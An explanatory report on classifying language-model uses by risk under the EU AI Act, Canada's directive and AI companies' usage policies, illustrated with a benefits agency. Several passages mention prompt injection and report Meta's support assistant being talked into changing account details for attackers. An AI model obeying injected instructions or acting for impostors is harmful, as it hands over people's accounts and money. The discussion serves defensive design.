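# Matching language models to uses by risk: where external checks and human oversight are required

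## What does it mean to sort language-model uses by risk?

Sorting language-model uses by risk means judging, before a model starts a task, what could go wrong and how badly, and using that judgment to decide which checks the task needs. A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. The leading models are general-purpose, so the same model can summarise a meeting, answer a customer, score a job application or operate other software. The company that trains such a model often sees little of what its customers do with it. The European Union has made this kind of sorting law in its AI Act, and AI companies have put their own versions into the usage policies that customers must accept.

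A public agency that pays housing benefit might buy access to one language model and use it in four ways: (a) to help staff draft internal notes; (b) to answer customers' questions about the rules, in a chat window behind a login; (c) to recommend to caseworkers which applicants are eligible; and (d) to run an assistant, open to anyone, that can change account details, including the bank account that receives the money. A wrong date in (a) takes the note's author a few seconds to correct, but the same error in (c) may leave a family unable to pay its rent.

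Each of these uses involves at least two organisations. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. The laboratory that trained the model is a provider, and the agency is a deployer. If the agency commissions a chatbot built on the model and launches it under its own name, it is also the provider of that chatbot. The distinction matters because the laboratory knows how it trained and tested the model, while the agency knows who will read the output and what they will do next.

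### Why a model has no risk class of its own

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that asking whether a model is safe is meaningful only in a specified context. Their clearest example is a phishing email, whose text is ordinary (a deadline, a link). The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. They allowed exceptions, such as child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful however it is used, and they thought the argument weaker for accidents than for deliberate misuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that the claim is too sweeping because some safety measures belong in the model, others belong in the system or setting around it, and choosing between them takes judgement. The two positions are closer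 than their titles suggest, and sorting uses by risk requires only the weaker claim that facts about the model don't settle which risk class a use belongs to.

The best evidence for that claim concerns people relying on flawed medical or legal advice, which Narayanan and Kapoor set aside as a case where it made sense to study the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten written medical scenarios to three models and to 1,298 adults in the UK. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group who mostly used internet search or what they already knew. The models alone chose the right next step, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than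 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

Part of the loss occurred because users left out information the model needed, as they did in the opening messages of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Part occurred after the model replied. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. The models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and a newer one may well get more information from a patient. But no test of the model alone would have revealed the gap. Models sometimes scored above 80% on examination questions about the same conditions on which the people using them scored below 20%.

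Other users can get a very different result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The two trials differ in their tasks as well as their participants, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to medical training alone. Even so, the question of whether a model is good at diagnosis has no single answer across the two trials.

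The idea that risk depends on use is familiar in safety engineering. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it needs a limit on the force it can apply to frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important control may be a way to disable its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. They also report that assessing a component apart from its use is hard even for something as simple as an electric car motor, because the analyst has to work through every arrangement of wheels and axles it might be used in. A general-purpose language model has far more possible arrangements than a motor. Use classes therefore differ from the capability thresholds in AI laboratories' frontier safety frameworks, which concern what a model could do, such as help to make a biological weapon,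 regardless of a particular deployer's purpose.

### Probability, severity, and whether anyone can catch or undo the error

EU law defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues distinguish risk from hazard and harm. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a swimming pool. The harm is a non-swimmer drowning in it, and the risk is how likely and how severe that harm would be. A model's tendency to produce false statements is a hazard in every use, but Derczynski and colleagues point out that the risk may be high when someone wants political information and low when someone is writing fiction.

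Two more factors do much of the work in practice: whether anyone will notice an error in time, and whether anyone can undo it afterwards. In principle both are already inside the definition, since an unnoticed error is likelier to do harm and a reversible harm is less severe. It helps to pull them out, because a deployer can often change them when it cannot change the model. In the simplest form:

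expected harm per output = p × (1 − d) × (1 − u) × s

Here p is the probability that an output contains a harmful error, d the chance that somebody notices before it takes effect, u the share of the damage that someone can later repair, and s the severity if nobody does anything. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agency's model makes such an error in 2% of outputs, or 20 in every 1,000. If staff rereading their own notes in (a) notice nine errors in ten, two remain, and a colleague can correct those whenever they turn up. If caseworkers in (c) notice only half, ten households get a wrong recommendation that goes through. An appeal may restore the money months later, but it will not restore a lost tenancy. The risk differs between the two uses even though p is the same. A product of this kind can also come out equal for one ruined life and a thousand small annoyances, which is a good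 reason to sort uses into classes rather than simply rank them by a single number.

Lawmakers and researchers have both identified these extra factors. *Article 7* of the AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use to the law's high-risk list, including whether a person can override the system, whether the people affected can realistically opt out, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Under the article, damage to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. By that standard, an appeals office would do little to lower the risk of (c).

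Some irreversible actions do little harm, however. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined 998,481 of its customers' tool calls, the steps in which a model operates other software. It classed 0.8% of them as irreversible and found signs of some human involvement in 73%. Its example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which cannot be undone but usually hurts no one. The figures are rough because a model did the classifying and Anthropic could see only part of its customers' systems. They suggest that most of what models do with tools is low in risk, but the sample still includes about 8,000 irreversible actions, and Anthropic warns that the averages can hide the dangerous deployments.

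### The four use classes

| Use class | Defining test | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal-risk | Errors are cheap, visible and easily undone | (a) Drafting internal notes that their author will rewrite |
| Limited-risk | The main danger is that people do not know they are dealing with a machine or with machine-made content | (b) Answering customers' questions about the rules |
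| High-risk | The use can affect a person's health, rights, money, work, or access to housing, education or essential services | (c) Recommending who is eligible for a benefit |
| Adversarial public | Anyone can reach the system, including people who deliberately try to make it misbehave | (d) An open assistant that can change account details |

The labels minimal, limited and high risk resemble those in the pyramid that regulators usually use to explain the AI Act. The Belgian telecoms regulator BIPT, for instance, describes limited-risk systems as those subject to transparency duties, such as telling users that they are interacting with an AI. "Limited risk" is a common label, but the Act does not define it as a category. The table omits the pyramid's top level, prohibited uses, because it sorts only uses that a deployer might go ahead with.

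The adversarial public class comes from security engineering, where designers assume an attacker and work out what the attacker could reach. It can overlap with any of the other classes. Use (d) is also high-risk, because it controls where people's money goes. A public chatbot that writes birthday poems would be minimal-risk apart from its exposure, and use (b) would join the adversarial class if the agency removed the login. Exposure to attackers changes the meaning of p. Ordinary customers run into errors at some average rate, but an attacker searches for an input that works and repeats it, or hides instructions in text that the model will process, a technique known as prompt injection.

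A real counterpart to use (d) is the AI support assistant that Meta announced in March 2026 to help Facebook and Instagram users with account problems. By June, attackers were getting into other people's accounts by asking the assistant to change the account details, according to *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People's Instagram* (Tangermann, 2026). *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Meta later put the number of stolen Instagram accounts at more than 20,000.

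A use can also move from one class to another without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a customer in (b) types in her income and asks whether it is worth applying. If the chatbot answers no and she gives up, it has in effect made an eligibility decision that no caseworker will see. EU law distinguishes the intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions and sales material, from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside that purpose that people can be expected to make of the system. A deployer that classifies (b) only by its intended purpose will get the class wrong.

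The class of a use determines which safeguards it needs. Disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, or that AI helped to produce advice or a decision about them. In (b), a line at the top of the chat window would be enough. Disclosure doesn't help in (d), because the attacker already knows that the assistant is a machine. There the agency needs an external arbiter, a check outside the model that can block, correct or overrule the model's output, such as a separate program that refuses to change a bank account until the owner has proved who they are. In (c), the arbiter might be a simple calculation that compares the applicant's income with the legal limit. Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person understand, correct, override or stop a system. A caseworker who must approve each recommendation before it takes effect is a "human in the loop", which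 is one of several forms of oversight.

### From model cards to tiers for agents

The practice of writing down what a model is for goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, in which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release each model with a document of a page or two covering its performance and intended use. The intended-use section names the main uses, the main users and the uses that are out of scope. They modelled the out-of-scope entry on the warning labels on food and toys, and one of their sample warnings reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). This format suits a model with one job, such as the smile detector and the toxic-comment detector covered by the two cards they wrote out in full.

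No developer can finish such a list for a general-purpose language model. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found model cards that exclude safety-critical systems as a group. It also found that the card for Falcon-180B, an openly released language model, places out of scope any production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation". That wording excludes no specific use and leaves the assessment to the deployer. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* sorts models by capability and by how openly the provider releases them, but notes that application developers still have to evaluate specific uses. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), which uses a language model to write the cards, still includes intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses in its template.

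Derczynski and colleagues proposed risk cards in 2023 to try to fill this gap. They considered model cards too narrow, because many risks recur across models, and general catalogues of harm too broad to guide any single assessment. A risk card describes one risk. It explains whom the risk can hurt, how, and what has to happen first, and it includes sample prompts with the harmful text they produced. An assessor picks the cards that fit an application. For the benefits agency, a card on false information would hardly matter in (a) but would matter a great deal in (c). The chosen cards describe the dangers, but someone still has to decide how much checking those dangers require.

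Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, take that further step for agents, systems in which a language model plans and carries out actions with other software. They sort deployments into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure. The critical tier, where harm is irreversible, includes healthcare and critical infrastructure. The high tier, where harm is significant but recoverable, includes hiring systems and the management of financial accounts. The moderate tier includes scheduling and content generation, and the low tier includes drafting that a person reviews. Oversight increases with the tier, from a light self-assessment in the low tier to independent attack testing in the critical tier, which also requires a person who can step in before harm becomes irreversible.

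Syed and colleagues say that nobody has yet validated the framework empirically, and some of the placements are debatable. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a machine made a mistake, so "recoverable" is too optimistic a label for such errors. Their worked example, an agent that drafts clinical notes for a physician to approve, is in the critical tier even though human-reviewed drafting is supposed to be low, apparently because the field of use matters more than the presence of a reviewer. The tiers also don't depend on who has access to the system, though the paper discusses attacks at length elsewhere. An assistant that manages financial accounts would be in the same tier whether it was open only to a dozen trained clerks or to everyone on the internet.

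## How do governments assign uses to risk classes?

The European Union assigns a use to a class mainly by comparing its purpose with lists in the law. Canada's federal government has departments fill in a questionnaire about each automated decision system, and the score sets the class. The United States and South Korea have each defined a single class of "high-impact" uses. In all four places, the organisation that builds or runs the system usually classifies it first, and often has something to gain from a low classification.

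### Working through the EU AI Act

The Act covers only AI systems, meaning machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A chatbot built on a language model qualifies, but a fixed formula that compares an applicant's income with the legal limit may not. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), not every automated decision system falls within the Act. These guidelines are the best available indication of how regulators will read the law, but they would not bind a court even in final form.

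The next check is Article 5, which bans some practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists nine, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The benefits agency would almost certainly break the law if it scored residents on their social media posts and cut benefits for those with low scores.

The ninth ban comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system meant for that purpose, or one that can foreseeably and repeatably produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Whether an image generator is legal can therefore depend on its filters, although safeguards seldom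 change the class of a use elsewhere in the Act.

If no ban applies, Article 6 gives two routes into the high-risk class. The product-safety route covers AI that is a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as one example. Under the 2026 amendments, AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A chat feature that helps hospital staff find a menu setting would probably no longer count, but one that suggests the dose a pump should deliver still would.

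Most high-risk uses of language models fall under the list in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system used in one of these areas is high-risk under the list only if it is intended for a purpose named there. For public benefits, those purposes are evaluating whether people are eligible for essential assistance, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming it. The law firm Freshfields finds a common pattern in the Commission's examples, which is that AI is high-risk where it materially influences decisions about people's opportunities, access to services or rights.

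Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent's legal position also depends on its field, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, and hardly at all on its internal design. They place an agent that ranks job candidates in the high-risk class. A customer-service agent that issues refunds is subject only to transparency requirements under the Act, unless it is used in credit or insurance decisions.

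### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system as not high-risk even though its use falls under Annex III. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, and it must do no more than one of the following:

- carry out a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
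- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

At the benefits agency, a tool that files incoming letters by type could qualify for the exemption, as could one that corrects the grammar of a decision letter after the caseworker has decided. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as people's finances, health, reliability or behaviour. Use (c), which recommends who is eligible for a benefit, does almost exactly that, so it would stay high-risk even if its recommendation were only one input among several.

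The caseworker's approval would not lower the system's risk class either. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect the class because it does not change what the system is for. LexBlog quotes the draft as ruling out an exemption obtained "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The kind of involvement can still be evidence that a task is narrow or preparatory. Keeping the class unchanged makes sense because human oversight is itself a duty for high-risk systems (Article 14). If the mere presence of a reviewer lowered the class, the duty to make that reviewer effective would no longer apply.

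A provider who relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The provider must still name the condition it relies on when registering, but the 2026 amendments removed the requirement to include a short summary of the grounds for the exemption. Outsiders will be able to see that the provider considers an eligibility-related tool "preparatory", but not its reasons.

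### Transparency duties and the unregulated remainder

Article 50 also sets transparency duties for some systems, including high-risk ones, based on what the system does. For example, a recruitment chatbot that interviews and ranks applicants is high-risk, and applicants must also be told that they are talking to a machine.

"Limited risk" is a poor description of the law. The European Commission's web page lists it as the third of four risk levels. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) counts only three levels, because legal scholars have argued that limited risk is not a distinct one. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), calls the same category "transparency risks". "Limited risk" is harmless as shorthand for a chatbot whose only duty is disclosure, but it becomes a problem when a deployer assumes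 that a system with a disclosure notice cannot also be high-risk.

Most other AI systems, including spam filters and the agency's drafting aid in use (a), are "unregulated" only in the sense that the AI Act adds no safeguards of its own to the system. Providers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and data protection and consumer law continue to apply.

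### When a deployer becomes a provider

A general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose to compare with a list of high-risk uses, so the draft guidelines classify it by how the provider presents it. If the instructions, contracts and advertising describe a tool for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk because its intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service does not change this if the provider's own examples promote them.

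Providers therefore have a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses clearly, which shifts the provider's duties to a customer who adopts such a use anyway. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the benefits agency buys an office chatbot whose provider rules out eligibility decisions, and a manager uses it to recommend who should receive housing benefit. The agency, which did not train the model, then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must manage the risks, write the technical documentation and show that the system is accurate.

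Under the 2026 amendments that the European Union adopted, the original provider must give the agency documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and provide technical access for testing. It can be fined if it does not. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one. The agency would then have to meet a developer's duties without knowing the system as well as its developer does. It would do better to plan for the high-risk use from the start and buy the model on terms that allow it, because Article 25 also requires the supplier of a model in a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and access it will provide.

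### The EU timetable

Many of these rules do not apply yet. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, signed the amending regulation on 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the Official Journal records the Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's on 29 June. The regulation mainly changed the dates when the rules apply. It also added the paragraphs on safety components to Article 6, but left the Article 6(3) exemption and the Annex III list unchanged.

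| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

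Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A system that conforms to these standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management.

As the last row of the table shows, a high-risk system already in service on 2 December 2027 falls under the new duties only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that launched use (c) in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties applied. Its applicants would be exposed to the same errors as applicants under a system launched a month later.

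### Canada's questionnaire and its four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal institutions and sets its scope by the type of decision rather than the technology. It covers any system, tool or statistical model used to make an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment. It would therefore cover the fixed income formula that might fall outside the EU's definition of AI.

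Before a system goes live, the department responsible must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. This is a questionnaire about the project, the decision, the people it affects and the data. The answers add up to a raw impact score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. A score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. Other questions cover safeguards, such as consultation and data quality checks. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points has 15% deducted from its raw score.

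Each level has a fixed set of requirements. The main ones in the version of the directive in force in April 2024 were as follows.

| Level | Typical effects of the decision | Peer review | Who may decide | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | None | The system alone | None |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | Required | The system alone | None |
| III | Hard to reverse and ongoing | Required | A person must make the final decision | Deputy head of the institution |
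| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | Required, with at least two experts | A person must make the final decision | Treasury Board |

For peer review, the department consults qualified experts, who may come from a university, another government body or a specialist firm, and publishes the review or a plain-language summary before launch. It can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Staff training requirements also increase with the level, from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV, where the department also checks that staff have completed them. At the higher levels, anyone refused a benefit must receive an explanation with the decision.

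With this design, a department knows what it must do as soon as it has a score. But when a score is just above the boundary between two levels, safeguards can lower it enough to remove the requirement for a human decision. Suppose an eligibility tool has a raw score of 55%, which puts it in Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department has good answers to the safeguard questions, the deduction takes the score below 50% and the tool drops to Level II, where it may decide alone. Consultation and clean data are useful, but they don't replace a person who can notice that a particular family's case is unusual. Under the EU scheme, the use would stay in the high-risk class despite such safeguards.

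Canada is stricter than the EU about outside scrutiny. From Level II upwards, someone outside the project team normally examines the system. Under the EU Act, providers of most Annex III systems, including those for public benefits, assess their own compliance without an outside body.

### "High-impact" uses in the United States and South Korea

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. For these uses, an agency must, among other things, test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and were required to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the requirements by then,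 unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memorandum does not bind private companies or state governments, which run many American benefit programmes.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also applies to private companies. Its high-impact class covers systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including healthcare, energy, hiring, loan screening and public services. Operators must manage the risks, keep the system under human supervision and be able to explain its results. They decide whether a system is high-impact, but they can ask the science ministry to confirm. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

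### The four uses at the benefits agency

Applied to the agency's four uses, the EU and Canadian schemes give these results. The Canadian column treats the agency as a federal institution.

| Use | EU AI Act | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Drafting internal notes | No duties specific to the system | Outside the directive, unless the notes assess a client |
| (b) Answering questions about the rules | Transparency duties; high-risk if the agency means it to evaluate eligibility | Outside the directive while it gives only general information |
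| (c) Recommending who is eligible | High-risk, with no exemption because it profiles applicants | Covered, probably at Level III |
| (d) Open assistant that can change account details | Probably transparency duties only | Probably outside the directive |

The two schemes agree about (c), the clearest case. In Canada its exact level would depend on the score, but wrongly refusing someone a housing benefit can have ongoing effects that are hard to reverse, which is how the directive describes Level III. In both schemes, the class of (b) depends on what the agency intends. If the agency advertised the chatbot as a way to "Find out if you qualify", it would struggle to argue that the chatbot only gives general information.

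The rules place use (d) in too low a risk class. Annex III covers decisions about who is entitled to a benefit, whereas the assistant changes where the money goes, which makes it legally similar to the refund agents that Nannini and colleagues place under the transparency rules. Yet a thief who persuades the assistant to change a bank account can take a household's entire payment. Neither the EU's lists nor the scope of the Canadian directive depends on who can reach the system or how hard they might try to misuse it. The EU Act requires cybersecurity only for systems classed as high-risk. Data protection law would still require the agency to keep account details secure, but the AI rules alone would require little more for its most exposed system than a notice telling users that it is a machine.

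### How reliable is the sorting?

Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider or deployer chooses whichever reading of risk puts its system in a lower class. The Act does not specify how to measure the probability or severity of a harm, and the Commission has published no method for calculating risk.

Probability gives providers the most room to argue for a low risk class. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in every 10,000 conversations with an agency's chatbot causes serious harm, and that the chatbot holds 50,000 conversations a year. The probability of serious harm is 0.01% per conversation, but the probability of at least one serious harm during the year is more than 99%. Both figures are correct, and a provider that wants a low class will report the first. A provider can also estimate probability only from the harms it has recorded, which rewards it for not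 looking for harm, because the estimate is zero if it keeps no records.

Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. They also argue that the Act's structure already implies assessing severity first. Lawmakers put uses on the Annex III list because the possible harm is severe, and a low probability matters only later, when a provider seeks an exemption. Multiplying probability by severity from the outset could cause a catastrophic but rare harm to be rated as minor.

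They are concerned about what the rules permit, and do not document companies doing it. The lists also limit how far companies could do it. A provider cannot take use (c) out of the high-risk class by choosing different statistics, because Annex III names its purpose and profiling rules out the exemption. Providers can still influence the classification through how they describe a system's purpose and what they call "preparatory", which makes the loss of the published summary more serious. Canadian departments also score themselves, but they have to publish the results.

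Even an honest organisation can get the class wrong. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could assign the classes. They had one model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each designed to fit one of four classes: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk. A smaller model, Mistral Small 3.2, then looked up relevant articles of the Act and assigned each description to a class. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of systems put in a class that belong there) with recall (the share of systems belonging in a class that the model put there).

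| Class | Descriptions in the test | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

The model recognised only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk systems, and it put far too many systems in the limited class. Most of those mistakes would lead a deployer to give an unnecessary notice. Its errors on high-risk systems are more worrying. Although recall was 0.88, the model missed about 10 of 86, and any that it placed in a lower class would have gone into use without the safeguards the law requires.

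These numbers do not measure how well AI can classify real systems. Davvetas and colleagues present the test as a demonstration. The model they used is small by current standards, so a stronger one would probably do better. But the descriptions were easier to classify than real cases, because a model wrote them to match the legal text. Some labels are also doubtful. One system labelled high-risk manipulates social media content to influence voters, and the researchers accept that it might be prohibited.

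Another reason for the model's poor results on the two lower classes is that the researchers defined limited risk by Article 50 together with Article 10, which sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems. They therefore graded the model on a distinction that the law does not make. A deployer who wants help from a language model should ask it about the Act's criteria one at a time, such as whether the system evaluates anyone's eligibility for a benefit, and have a lawyer check any answer that would take the system out of the high-risk class.

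## What safeguards do AI companies require for high-risk uses?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google allow businesses to use their language models in decisions about people's health, jobs, money and benefits only if a person takes part. The companies set the conditions in their usage policies, which matter partly because the law is slower to take effect. The EU's duties for most high-risk uses start in December 2027, whereas Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026 and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November.

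### Anthropic's eleven high-risk areas

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed of the three. Its high-risk requirements apply when someone uses Claude, the company's language model, to give a recommendation in any of eleven areas.

| Area | Examples of recommendations that trigger the requirements |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advice on a person's rights or liability; documents for them to sign or file |
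| Medical | Diagnosis, treatment, doses, interpretation of symptoms or test results |
| Finance | Which investments to buy or sell; what to deduct on a tax return |
| Credit | Approving, refusing or limiting a loan |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy; deciding a claim |
| Housing | Approving or ranking applications to rent or buy; starting an eviction |
| Employment | Ranking candidates, hiring, setting pay or shifts, dismissing staff |
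| Education and credentials | Admissions; marking exams that decide graduation or a licence |
| Healthcare access | Priority on a waiting list; eligibility for treatment |
| Public benefits and services | Eligibility for a benefit, its amount, its suspension |
| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil or administrative cases; immigration and asylum |

The list overlaps with the EU's Annex III on jobs, education and public benefits, but gives more space to personal advice, such as what to claim on a tax return. Anthropic is stricter than the EU about policing. Annex III permits many law enforcement uses with safeguards, but Anthropic bans customers from using Claude to make or suggest decisions to investigate, charge, arrest or sentence anyone, even if a human reviews the decision. The benefits agency could therefore ask Claude who should receive housing benefit, but not which claimants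 the police should investigate for fraud.

### The qualified reviewer and the notice

Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation, with the authority to change it, before it reaches someone who might rely on it or takes effect as a decision. It defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and with a licence if the law requires one for the work. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of the result. For use (c), a trained caseworker would qualify, but a temporary clerk who could only click "accept" would not.

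The word "meaningfully" is the weak point because the policy sets no minimum time per case, maximum caseload or required catch rate (the share of the model's errors that a check detects). A caseworker who gets through 200 recommendations a day might satisfy the wording even if she doesn't notice the model's mistakes.

The business must also clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, that it used AI to produce the recommendation. It does not have to name Claude or Anthropic. A separate rule requires public-facing chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but that rule would not inform a job applicant whose CV Claude ranked, because she never talks to the model.

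### Safety limits for machinery

The November 2026 policy also has controls for hardware, which Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents as an addition. They apply when a machine acts on Claude's output without human approval and can do one of six things:

- move through space that people share, as a vehicle or drone does;
- apply enough force to injure someone;
- control hazardous energy or materials;
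- act on the human body, for instance by adjusting a drug dose;
- control safety systems such as fire suppression or emergency shutoffs;
- run an industrial process in which a fault could hurt workers or the public.

A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. The equipment itself, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, must enforce safety limits such as a maximum speed, force, temperature or dose.

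An instruction to the model does not meet the requirement for independent limits. If the operator of a care-home robot tells Claude never to push harder than a certain force, Claude might comply nearly every time, but it can misread a situation, and an outsider can slip it other instructions through prompt injection. A force limit in the robot's motor controller works in both cases because the controller doesn't depend on the model. This kind of external arbiter is also inexpensive by the standards of robotics.

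Anthropic requires nothing similar in the eleven recommendation areas, where the human reviewer is the only check. Many of those decisions involve judgement that no simple controller could supply, but some have hard limits. For example, a benefit has a legal maximum and an income ceiling, and a few lines of ordinary code could block any recommendation that breaches them. The agency would be sensible to add that check even though its supplier does not require it.

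### What the requirements leave out

Anthropic's requirements for high-risk uses do not cover work that is related to a high-risk recommendation but does not provide one. Explaining what a law says is exempt as general information, as long as Claude does not apply the law to someone's circumstances. Internal drafting, research and summarising are also exempt, as is helping someone understand a decision that a qualified person has already given them. Applying a fixed rule or formula is exempt if the model exercises no judgement about the individual. For hardware, Anthropic exempts household devices whose worst failure would be an inconvenience, equipment that Claude only monitors, and commands that a qualified person reviews before a machine carries them out.

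For the benefits agency, these exclusions cover use (a), the internal notes, but may not fully cover use (b), the chatbot that answers questions about the rules. An answer that applies the rules to a customer's own income is probably advice on her legal rights. A qualified person would then have to review it before she saw it, which is hardly possible in a live chat. The agency would have to limit the chatbot to general information and pass personal questions to staff.

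The formula exclusion covers only steps that require no judgement, such as multiplying a verified income by a fixed rate. Reading payslips and deciding which payments count as income requires judgement, so the exclusion does not cover it, and most of the mistakes are likely to occur there.

The larger gap in the high-risk requirements is that they don't cover internal summaries. Suppose Claude condenses a 60-page case file into one page and leaves out a letter about the applicant's disability, and a caseworker relying on that page makes an unfair decision. The requirements would not have applied to the summary because it was not "the ultimate" recommendation. The EU similarly exempts preparatory tasks, but not when the system profiles people.

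### The exemption for favourable decisions

Where the law permits, Anthropic lets a business act on some recommendations without human review if they are wholly favourable to the person. The exemption covers only paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme, and granting or continuing a public benefit or service. A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify.

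At the benefits agency, a small difference in the recommended amount can determine whether a caseworker must review it. An applicant asks for €600 a month towards her rent, the full amount the rules allow in her case. If Claude recommends paying all of it, the agency can start the payments without a caseworker's review. If Claude recommends €550, this exemption no longer applies. A caseworker must then review the recommendation before it takes effect, and be free to raise the amount to €600 or change it in some other way. The agency should tell the applicant about the AI in both cases. The exemption removes only the review, although Anthropic makes this slightly less clear by adding that "legal obligations such as disclosure may still apply".

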